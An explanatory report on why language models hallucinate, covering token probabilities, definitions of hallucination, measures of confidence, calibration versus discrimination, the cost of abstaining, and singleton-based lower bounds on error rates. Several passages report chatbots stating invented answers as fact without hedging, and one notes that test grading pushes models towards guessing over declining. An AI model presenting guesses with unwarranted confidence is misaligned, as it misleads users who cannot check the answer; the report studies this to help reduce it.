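# Uncertainty and hallucination in language models: how gaps in training data lead to confident errors

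## How a language model answers a question, and what counts as a hallucination

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluent answers to questions on almost any subject, and some of those answers are false. A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as an invented reference or a wrong date. Hallucinations have become rarer since the first chatbots, but the best current models still produce them.

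A common explanation for hallucinations is that the model's training data has gaps. A common related proposal is to measure the model's uncertainty and distrust answers where it is high. Judging either the explanation or the proposal requires a basic understanding of how a model produces an answer.

### From text to probabilities

Suppose a user asks a model, "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" The correct answer is the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse. Before the model can process the question, software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A common word usually has its own token, while a rare surname may be split into several.

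The model itself is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the tokens so far and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

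p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token, and the bar means "given the tokens before it", which include the question. The procedure never looks up the prize in a table of winners, and the same calculation produces both correct and wrong names.

The weights get their values mainly in *pretraining*. Developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to make the actual token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token. Suppose a news story reads "The 2023 prize went to Jon Fosse". If the model gave "Jon" a probability of 50%, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. The penalty measures only how well the model predicts the text. As *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) points out, models absorb inaccurate and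 fictional statements along with true ones, and training has no explicit mechanism for telling them apart.

DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. Most developers do not publish what their training collections contain. Researchers did publish one collection, Dolma, which holds three trillion tokens. According to Barolo, 85.3% of them come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Every collection stops at some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. The Swedish Academy announced Fosse's prize in October 2023, so a model whose training text ends in the summer of 2023 cannot have learned the answer from it.

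A model that has only been pretrained continues text. Given the Nobel question, it may well produce more quiz questions, because such text often continues that way. *Post-training* turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on next-token prediction, using example dialogues in which a question gets a good answer (supervised fine-tuning). Then they usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. In the best-known version, people rank answers, and a second network learns to predict their rankings.

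Post-training has traditionally used far less data and computation than pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives an example with 0.6 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning and 4 trillion of pretraining. The gap in computation is smaller. Figures in Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, imply that the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Recent pipelines are more elaborate. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to reproduce what the specialists do.

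Most of what a model can state about the world comes from pretraining, while post-training mostly shapes how it answers. But post-training changes the same weights, so it also changes the probabilities of particular answers, including "I don't know".

### One answer out of many

Suppose a model answering the Nobel question assigns 60% to Jon Fosse, 30% to the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami and 10% to a third writer. These probabilities over the possible answers are the model's *answer distribution*.

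The software still has to choose a token. If it always takes the most probable one, this model answers "Fosse" every time. More often, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and about three replies in ten name Murakami. A setting called *temperature* adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to one. If we treat each name as a single token, a temperature of 0.5 turns 60, 30 and 10% into roughly 78, 20 and 2%, while a temperature of 2 turns them into about 47, 33 and 19%. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 therefore more than doubles the rate of wrong answers without changing the model's weights.

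Two things complicate estimating a model's uncertainty from these probabilities. First, many token sequences can express the same answer ("Jon Fosse", "It was Fosse"), so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. A model can therefore spread probability over many tokens without being unsure of the answer. Barolo imagines a model that has just written "The study found that" and gives its most likely next word, "participants", a probability of only 8%. The probability is low because English allows many continuations, not because the model is missing a fact. Second, many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the probability of the final answer then depends on that reasoning.

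A chatbot's user normally sees only the one answer that was drawn, not the probabilities behind it. If the draw lands on Murakami, the user reads "Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023," and the wording is the same whether the model gave Murakami a probability of 30% or 95%. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses almost exactly this sentence as its example of a false answer to an open question.

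### What counts as a hallucination

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, and reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of its most common meanings. Claude answered that it most commonly stands for "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials do not match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained by declining to answer or asking for context, as a careful human assistant would have done.

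These replies fit the definition above because they are false, plausible enough to mislead someone who does not know the abbreviation, and stated as fact. "I am not sure, but it may be a fund" would have been a wrong guess rather than a hallucination, because it expresses doubt. The definition deliberately leaves out the cause of the error. If it included only errors that fill a gap in the training data, the claim that gaps cause hallucinations would be true by definition, not something to test.

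Researchers have used the word "hallucination" in several ways. It entered the study of language models through machine translation, where, as Liu and colleagues recount, it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. The word came to mean a false statement about the world only as models began to answer questions without a source document.

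Two labels come from that history. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts a text that the user supplied. For example, a model given an article reporting Fosse's prize writes a summary in which Murakami wins it. An *extrinsic* hallucination, as the term is used here, contradicts facts about the world. The debate about training-data gaps is mainly about extrinsic hallucinations, because in those cases the model has only its training to draw on, rather than a supplied text that contains the right answer.

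*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines an extrinsic hallucination as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data, whether or not it is true. In the paper's example, a model with a September 2023 cutoff is asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris Games, and answers with the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer is wrong but agrees with the training data, so it does not count as a hallucination. The reason for this definition is that checking truth about the world requires an outside authority, which can be hard to find and is sometimes disputed, whereas the training data are well defined. But outsiders usually cannot inspect those data, and *HalluLens* itself has to assume that they include Wikipedia. A worse drawback for this report is that the definition excludes out-of-date answers, even though an event after the cutoff is about the plainest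 gap that training data can have.

A model can also make errors of reasoning when it has the facts right. It may correctly give Fosse's birth year as 1959 and the year of the prize as 2023, then subtract wrongly and give his age at the time as 74 instead of 64. *HalluGuard* (2026) counts such mistakes as hallucinations too. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it found that 98.1% of the wrong outputs were reasoning errors and 1.9% were factual. On a test of following instructions, the shares were 88.9% and 11.1%. Both tests depend more on working through a task than on recalling facts, so the errors may divide quite differently on questions like the Nobel one. Still, on some tasks, most errors would remain even if the model had every fact it needed.

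Liu and colleagues also propose excluding cases in which a model's internal state is uncertain but its training has rewarded a confident-sounding answer anyway. Leaving those cases out here would be a mistake, because they are the ones that a measure of uncertainty can detect.

### The account in three claims

Developers have several ways of dealing with hallucinations.

- *Retrieval* searches a collection of documents, or the web, and places the passages it finds in front of the model before it answers.
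- *Fine-tuning* trains the finished model further on selected examples, to teach it new facts or to make it decline questions that it would get wrong.
- *Fact-checking* compares the model's statements with an outside source.
- *Uncertainty quantification* attaches to each answer a number for how unsure the model is, for instance by asking the Nobel question ten times and counting how often the same name comes back.

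The case for putting uncertainty quantification first rests on three claims:

1. Gaps in the training data cause confident errors.
2. A model's uncertainty reveals those gaps.
3. Measuring uncertainty is therefore a better remedy than retrieval, fact-checking or fine-tuning.

A gap here means a fact that the training text lacks, mentions rarely, or mentions far less often than a competing fact. Fosse's prize could be any of these. It is absent if the text ends before the announcement and rare if the text ends a few days after. Even text collected later might contain so many years of newspaper speculation about Murakami and the Nobel that it mentions Fosse's win far less often.

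Bang and colleagues list unseen or limited knowledge among the sources of hallucination, along with contradictory training data and errors in the model itself. They hold that a model should ideally recognise the limits of its knowledge and abstain. Barolo warns researchers to expect "confident hallucinations" on niche scientific subjects and in languages with little training data. Liu and colleagues describe, but do not share, the view that hallucination is mainly a failure to match confidence to accuracy.

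Their objection applies to the word "better" in the third claim. A model that abstains avoids a false statement, but the user still does not know who won the prize. Retrieval can supply the name, although the model may misread the retrieved passage or find conflicting sources. Anyone comparing remedies therefore has to specify whether the aim is to catch a wrong answer or to replace it with a right one, since a method could easily be good at catching errors and useless for correcting them.

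A more basic difficulty is that the first two claims seem to conflict. If gaps in the training data make a model confidently wrong, its uncertainty may not reveal them. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes "stubborn hallucinations", in which a model gives the same false answer in repeated samples with high confidence. Checks that look for disagreement among the samples miss these errors.

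The two claims can both be true only if "confident" means something different in each, such as the wording of an answer in the first and the probabilities behind it in the second. In the PGGB replies, "most commonly stands for" is confident wording, but Kalai and colleagues quote only one reply from each chatbot, and one reply doesn't show the probabilities behind it. In the Nobel example, if a model gives Murakami a 30% probability, ten sampled answers will usually include more than one name, which is a sign that the answer may be wrong. If the model gives him 95%, most sets of ten will name only Murakami, and the check will accept the wrong answer as reliable.

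## Confident errors and uncertain answers

When people call a chatbot's answer confident, they may mean that it sounds sure, that the model gives it a high probability, or that the model would give the same answer if asked again. Often all three are true, but when they aren't, it matters which one a user or a detection method relies on.

### Three measures of confidence

For a single answer to a single question, confidence could mean any of the following:

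- *Probability*: the share of the answer distribution that falls on the answer.
- *Consistency*: how often the model gives the same answer, in meaning, when someone asks the question repeatedly.
- *Stated confidence*: how sure the wording sounds, or the percentage the model reports when asked.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, turn consistency into a number. They sample k answers to the question and count how many contradict the answer A:

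consistency(A) = 1 − (number of samples that contradict A) / k

A model might give Barack Obama's date of birth as "1961" in one sample and "August 4, 1961" in another. The two replies do not contradict each other, so consistency stays at 1.

How consistently a model repeats an answer usually reflects the probability it assigns to that answer. At a temperature of 1, an answer with a probability of 60% appears in about 60% of samples, so anyone can estimate the probability by counting. This doesn't work if the software always takes the most probable token, because the answers are then perfectly consistent even if other answers hold 40% of the probability.

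Stated confidence is more loosely connected to both. The model also predicts the words around an answer, using probabilities learned from text whose writers rarely express doubt. "She was born on" can therefore be very probable even if the probability of what follows is spread over dozens of dates.

Suppose a user asks a model three times for the birthday of a little-known chemist, and it replies that she was born on 14 March, then on 2 August, then on 27 November. Each reply sounds certain, yet at least two are wrong, and each date has a consistency of only one third. The model's probability is almost certainly spread across different dates, because if one date held 90% of it, three draws would all differ less than 3% of the time. A user who asked only once would see one date stated as fact and could not tell from it that the model has no settled answer.

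A model may have learned a common misconception. For example, a user asks it ten times which man-made structure an astronaut on the Moon can see with the naked eye, and each time it answers "the Great Wall of China". No man-made structure is visible from the Moon without aid. Yet the wording is confident, the consistency is 1, and the probability is presumably close to 1, as they would be for ten correct answers about the capital of France.

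Gaps in training data can therefore cause confidently worded errors that are still detectable by measuring the model's uncertainty. In the birthday example, the model states one date confidently, but its probability is spread across different dates. In the misconception example, no measure of the model's confidence reveals the error.

### How often wrong answers carry a warning

Most users ask once and read the reply, so the wording is the only one of the three measures they see. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested how much users can learn from it. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights), including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and one without its key reference. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of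 which tribe was this chief?"

Two raters marked the answers right or wrong and sorted the wording into three levels. "Hedged" answers used phrases such as "I think" or "might", and "assertive" answers used words such as "definitely". Everything in between, including plain statements and words such as "likely", counted as "qualified". The prompts contained no request for a confidence level, so any hedging was spontaneous.

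The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged answers were also wrong 40.2% of the time, so the lack of a hedge is weak evidence that an answer is right.

A standard way to summarise such a signal is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 for the wording, and their hedging rates show why it is so low. In about 22% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, only the wrong answer is hedged, and in about 8% only the right one is. In the remaining 70% or so, both answers are hedged or neither is, so hedges don't help a reader tell which is right.

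These figures pool the complete and incomplete questions. For the complete questions alone, the share of wrong answers that were unhedged was slightly higher, at 77.7%. When the key reference was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the prompts and otherwise mostly answered as if nothing were missing. The answers they did give were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet the models hedged their wrong answers to incomplete questions only a little more often (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that could be chance. They mentioned the missing context or stated which chief, team or country they had assumed in only 27 of 471 attempted answers.

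The study's limits affect how far to trust the 75.3%. Answers with words like "likely" counted as "unhedged", so some of those wrong answers did express slight doubt. The raters at first agreed only moderately on the wording, then reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and rescoring. The models also had instructions to answer "accurately and concisely", and asking for concision may well discourage caveats. All five models were open-weight and ran on low or no reasoning settings, so the rate could differ for the strongest commercial models.

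The more important limitation here is that the study measures only stated confidence. Sadi and colleagues planned to ask the questions repeatedly but did not, and the service that hosted the models returned no probabilities. Their data therefore cannot show whether an unhedged error is like the birthday error, which a second or third sample would expose, or like the Great Wall error, which resampling would not expose.

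A model's wording can be a better guide to whether its answer is right when the prompt asks it to express uncertainty. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, drew on psychological studies to compile a table of 115 English expressions of uncertainty with the probabilities people attach to them, from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite". They prompted two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, to use such expressions in their answers, and used the table to convert the expressions into confidence scores. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the scores separated right from wrong answers clearly better than chance. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the scores did better than a method based on token probabilities and one based on repeated sampling.

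On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's scores fell below an AUROC of 0.5, meaning its wording tended to be more doubtful for right answers than for wrong ones. Part of the problem is that models often use words such as "possible" for answers with much less uncertainty than people mean by them. Duan and colleagues got better results by using each model's past answers to estimate how often those with a given expression were right. A program can apply this correction, but an ordinary reader takes the words in their usual sense.

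Readers also respond to style. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. This suggests that a fluent reply can earn trust regardless of its accuracy. The researchers varied how conversational the chatbot was, not how much it hedged, so the result bears only indirectly on stated confidence.

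In *When Should I Trust This?*, Augenstein (2026) tested explicit confidence indicators on answers to gardening, mathematical and medical questions with 5,151 people. The indicators changed people's first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. Indicators therefore matter most when readers cannot check the answer, which is also when misleading indicators do the most harm. In the accompanying interviews and survey, people disagreed about what an AI system's "confidence" means, which is understandable because the word can refer to at least three different measurements.

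### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a chatbot showed a percentage beside every answer. How would anyone judge whether the percentages were good?

One standard for a model's confidence scores is *calibration*, the agreement between confidence and accuracy on average. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are right. Another standard is *discrimination*, how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Researchers have often reported good calibration in language models, but this does not prove that the models can tell which of their answers are false.

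Yona and colleagues show with a simple example that a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In their example, a model reports 60% confidence in every answer and 60% of its answers are right, so its calibration is perfect. But right and wrong answers all have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. A threshold of 50% accepts every answer and a threshold of 70% rejects every answer, so a user can't filter out the errors without also losing the right answers.

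A model can also have perfect discrimination but terrible calibration. If it reported 99% for each right answer and 98% for each wrong one, its wrong answers would look safe, even though a threshold of 98.5% would catch every error. Developers could repair this model by relabelling its scores, but relabelling can't help the model that reports 60% for everything, because its scores are all the same.

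Catching errors therefore depends on discrimination. Yona and colleagues collected AUROC values from earlier studies of factual question answering and found that most lay between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when it wrote biographies. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The values are still far above the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found for unprompted wording, although the studies used different questions and models. Models probably carry information about their own errors that their wording leaves out.

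### What it costs to decline

A developer could use such a score to make the model abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes wrong answers but also right answers with low scores. To see how many, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong.

The researchers gave each simulated answer a randomly drawn confidence score. Scores for right answers came from a beta distribution weighted towards high values (parameters 1.8 and 1.0, average 0.64), and scores for wrong answers came from one weighted towards low values (parameters 1.0 and 1.3, average 0.43). The researchers made the two distributions overlap heavily to reproduce confidence profiles measured in real models. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so that any remaining loss had to come from weak discrimination (the AUROC was 0.71).

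In this simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range in the literature, the share discarded was still about 28%. It fell below 5% only with an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which no method the researchers knew of had reached on questions that demand factual knowledge.

The error rate in these figures is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. For 1,000 questions, with 750 right and 250 wrong answers at the start, the results work out as follows:

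| AUROC | Right answers discarded | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Share of remaining answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 360 | 50 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 28% | 540 | 50 | 8% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% | over 712 | 50 | under 7% |

At an AUROC of 0.71, the model declines 590 of the 1,000 questions, and 12% of the answers it gives are still wrong. To cut that share to 5%, the model would have to discard about 97% of its right answers, assuming the simulated curves hold at their extreme end. Those curves were chosen for a demonstration, so the 97% figure is not an estimate for a real model.

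The other figures also depend on the shape of the curves. Two scores with the same AUROC can differ in how many errors sit at the very top, where removing them means discarding the most right answers. Yona and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the whole curve of errors against right answers kept instead of a summary number.

On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Yona and colleagues found that most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors. The models with fewer errors achieved this by declining often, so they also gave fewer right answers. None combined a high share of right answers with a low share of wrong ones. The grading of such tests pushes developers towards guessing, but even a developer who ignored test scores would face this trade-off.

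### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose a way to avoid the choice between answering and abstaining. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for *confident* errors, meaning false information given without appropriate qualification. A wrong answer with a suitable hedge would then count as a guess for the user to consider, much as it does under the definition used here. They also add a standard for how much hedging is appropriate, which they call *faithful uncertainty*. The wording should match the model's internal uncertainty, which they measure by consistency.

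If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, 60 of them should be right. If it must avoid false statements, it has to decline all 100 questions and lose the 60 right answers. Answering without hedging would produce 40 confident errors. With faithful uncertainty, the model gives all 100 answers and marks each as a moderately likely guess. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, this last policy would turn the 590 refusals into hedged answers, 390 of them right.

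The proposal is also more feasible than eliminating false statements, which would require a model's output to match the world even when the model may lack the information to check. To express uncertainty faithfully, the output only has to match the model's own answer distribution, which its weights determine completely. If a model gives Haruki Murakami a 30% probability of being the prize winner, it can write "possibly Murakami" without information about who actually won. Training it to do so is a further problem, but missing facts about the world don't prevent it.

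To score an answer, Yona and colleagues compare its consistency with its *decisiveness*, the probability a reader would give the statement judging by the wording alone:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − consistency|

A longer answer's score is the average of its statements' scores. If a statement with no hedging has a decisiveness of 1, each of the three birthdays scores 1 − |1 − ⅓|, or one third. On a version of this measure that weights all levels of consistency equally, current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, only somewhat better than the 0.5 that a model would score if it always sounded certain.

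A model could avoid "hallucinating" by hedging every answer. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that uniform hedging would be useless, since the reader could not tell a solid answer from a shaky one, but their measure does not fully rule it out. By the formula, a model that worded every answer as a 50% guess would score 0.75 with equal weighting, above the current models, although its wording would carry no information. Anyone who trains a model towards this score should therefore also check discrimination.

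Hedging does not remove the trade-off either. The score behind the hedge separates right from wrong answers no better than before, and someone still has to decide what to do with 390 right and 200 wrong guesses. With faithful uncertainty, the user makes that decision, often with information that the model lacks, such as how much harm an error would do and whether the answer is easy to check. A 66% chance of being right is enough for a pub quiz, but for the dose of a medicine it is a reason to look the answer up. Users who want a quick, definite reply may find the hedges tiresome, and Yona and colleagues suggest hedging only the doubtful detail, such as a single date in a long answer.

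The Great Wall example is a harder case for the proposal. The model gives the false answer ten times out of ten, so its consistency is 1. Faithful uncertainty then calls for stating the answer flatly, which earns a perfect faithfulness score. Wording that matches the model's internal state therefore leaves the user as misled as before.

Yona and colleagues accept this. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and hold that only giving the model more knowledge can remove them. Under their definition, these errors are still hallucinations, though faithful ones. They present the proposal as a complement to work on the model's knowledge. Under the proposal, "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer again.

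That reply is consistent, but it narrows what the proposal can achieve. With faithful uncertainty, a user who asks once would learn roughly what another user learns by asking ten times. That would fix the birthday example, but it wouldn't help where all ten answers agree on a falsehood. Most readers would also take "I am confident" to mean that the answer is true, while under the proposal it would mean that the model answers consistently. Those meanings are nearly equivalent only if consistent answers are nearly always right.

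The same limit applies when a model can search the web. Yona and colleagues argue that a model should search when it is unsure, such as about a birthday, and can skip the search when it is sure. A model that is confidently wrong about the Great Wall would then skip the search that could have corrected it.

Some researchers think that even a model's honest mistakes may be detectable, because its internal state can encode that a statement is false even as the model keeps producing it. A *correctness probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from that state whether an answer is right, could then detect them. Yona and colleagues think such signals are worth looking for but doubt that one exists for the whole range of obscure facts. They point out that probes trained on one kind of question have often worked poorly on others.

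## Facts that are missing or rare in the training data

A model that has learned arithmetic can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 even if no training text compares those two numbers. It can't work out a person's birthday this way, because the person's name, profession and home town don't rule out any of the 365 dates, and neither do the birthdays of a million other people. A model can give the right date reliably only if its training text contained the date and its weights retained it.

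In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) call facts that follow a rule *systematic* and facts that follow none *arbitrary*, such as what a certain Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. Gaps in the data should matter most for arbitrary facts, because a model cannot work out a missing one by reasoning. Web text is also so skewed toward common facts that most of the knowledge in it appears infrequently, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026).

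### Estimating what the data leave out

Nobody can list the birthdays missing from the training data, but researchers can estimate how often they come up. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears many times, while 200 people's birthdays, called *singletons*, appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention is about someone whose birthday is not in the collection is 200/1,000, or 20%. Statisticians call this chance the *missing mass*.

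To see why this works, we can hide one of the 1,000 mentions and check whether the other 999 include the same person. They do if the hidden mention is of Einstein, but not if it is a singleton. If we repeat this for every mention, the hidden one is about somebody new in 200 of the 1,000 cases. The next mention is in almost the same position as the hidden one, so it should be about somebody new roughly 20% of the time. The estimate's typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of mentions, so it is tiny for large collections.

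The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. The people whose birthdays are missing from the collection could easily outnumber those whose birthdays are in it, since writers rarely mention them.

### A floor under the error rate

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to prove a minimum rate of hallucination. Roughly, a calibrated model generates false arbitrary facts at least as often as singletons occur in its training data. In symbols, with a probability of at least 99% over the random draw of the training data:

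hallucination rate ≥ M − Mis − 300 × |F|/|H| − 7/√n

Here M is the share of training facts that are singletons, n is the number of training documents, |F| is the number of true facts of the relevant type, and |H| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Mis is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1.

Kalai and Vempala group statements by the probability that a model gives them, and call the model calibrated if each group is as common in the model's output as in the source of its training text. The usual definition of calibration instead compares a model's confidence with its accuracy.

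The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, and each contains at most one fact.
- Everything in the training data is true.
- Plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.
- Every statement absent from the training data is equally likely to be true (*regularity*). A relaxed version lets the likelihoods differ by a limited factor.
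- The model generates text without a question to answer.

The assumptions of clean data and a static world make the model's task easier than it really is, so relaxing them should only add errors. The regularity assumption limits the theorem to arbitrary facts, because any pattern would make some statements missing from the training data more likely than others.

To see why the bound holds, suppose 20% of the facts in future text will be new. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must then be statements outside its training data. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

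The model could memorise all 200 singletons and still err 20% of the time, on people it has never encountered. The theorem does not explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the capitals of countries. References to books and articles also tend to appear in many places, yet models have often invented such references. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes for those errors, such as a model's limited capacity.

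The original bound is no use for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82, which reduces the lower bound to zero or below unless nearly every fact is a singleton. The bound works for facts like Alexa Wilkins's lunch, where the number of possible falsehoods is almost unlimited.

### Producing a true statement and recognising one

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) present a later version of the theory that covers birthdays and also allows for questions and the answer "I don't know". They compare generating a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that a calibrated model that would do badly at judging must also do badly at generating.

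In the simplest case, the model produces statements without being asked a question. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors, and the model has learned a distribution p̂. The error rate, err, is the share of the model's output that falls in E.

The judging task is a test with equal numbers of two sorts of item: statements from the training distribution and errors chosen at random from E. The model's own probabilities supply the verdicts. If p̂ gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, the verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The bound is then:

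err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training distribution above it.

The proof looks separately at the two ways a verdict can be wrong.

*The model accepts a falsehood.* Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting one adds that much to err_iiv. The model accepts a falsehood only if it generates it with probability above 1/|E|, and that probability counts toward err. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

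*The model rejects a truth.* If the rejected truths make up a share b of the training distribution, they make up b/2 of the test. If δ is small, about b of the model's output also consists of statements below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because at most |V| of these statements are true, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. So the false part is at least b − |V|/|E| − δ, or about twice what these mistakes add to err_iiv. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

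The bound is nearly tight for birthdays that never appear in the training text. If a model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each person, every statement falls just below the threshold. Used as a classifier, the model then rejects all statements, true or false, so err_iiv is one half. With δ at zero, the bound requires an error rate of at least 363/364, and the actual rate is 364/365.

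Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower the training loss. Once training has settled, no such easy improvement should remain.

For arbitrary facts in question form, Kalai and colleagues derive a new singleton bound. Let s be the share of the N training examples that are singletons, ignoring abstentions, and let every question have m possible wrong answers. With a probability of at least 99%:

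err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

They also prove that a calibrated model exists that does almost this well:

err ≤ s − s/(m + 1) + 13/√N

With a billion birthday mentions and a singleton share s of 20%, every calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 18.9%, and some calibrated model achieves 20.0%. With only 1,000 mentions, the lower bound is below zero, so it puts no limit on the error rate. The main part of the upper bound, s − s/(m + 1), is the error rate of a model that recites every birthday in its data and picks a random date for everyone else.

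### Whether errors must occur, and how many

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. Suppose there are at most K true facts, and U is the set of absent statements. Under the sparsity and regularity assumptions, an innovating model hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, whether or not it is calibrated. This is because any absent statement the model might generate has at most a K/|U| chance of being true.

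That result concerns only whether errors exist, so a model that produced one falsehood in a billion statements would satisfy it. Das and Srivastava also ask how many errors to expect. On average, at least a share 1 − K/|U| of the model's innovative output is false, which is nearly all of it when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. They also prove a minimum that holds with near certainty, but it is only 1/(K + 1) of the innovative output, and K may be in the millions.

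Their argument for that minimum is that a model must either scatter its probability over many statements absent from the training data, most of which are false, or concentrate it on one, which is almost certainly false. A larger training collection can reduce how much is missing, but it does not make it any safer for the model to produce statements that are not in the collection.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, and these models also hallucinated less when there were fewer singletons.

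The experiment also confirmed that miscalibration can reduce hallucination. Near the end of training, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This made T5-small, the smallest model, less calibrated and cut its hallucinations by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions hardly changed. Two GPT-2 models improved only when the repetition came early in training, and by just 8 to 10%. T5-small was generating more of the facts it had already learned well, not learning new ones, so the change does little to help a user who asks about an obscure person.

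### Counting facts in real training text

The theorems describe a model with perfect memory. Real models also forget facts that their training text did contain.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. For each of thousands of questions, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% for questions with about ten such documents to over 55% for those with about 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the documents in a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question.

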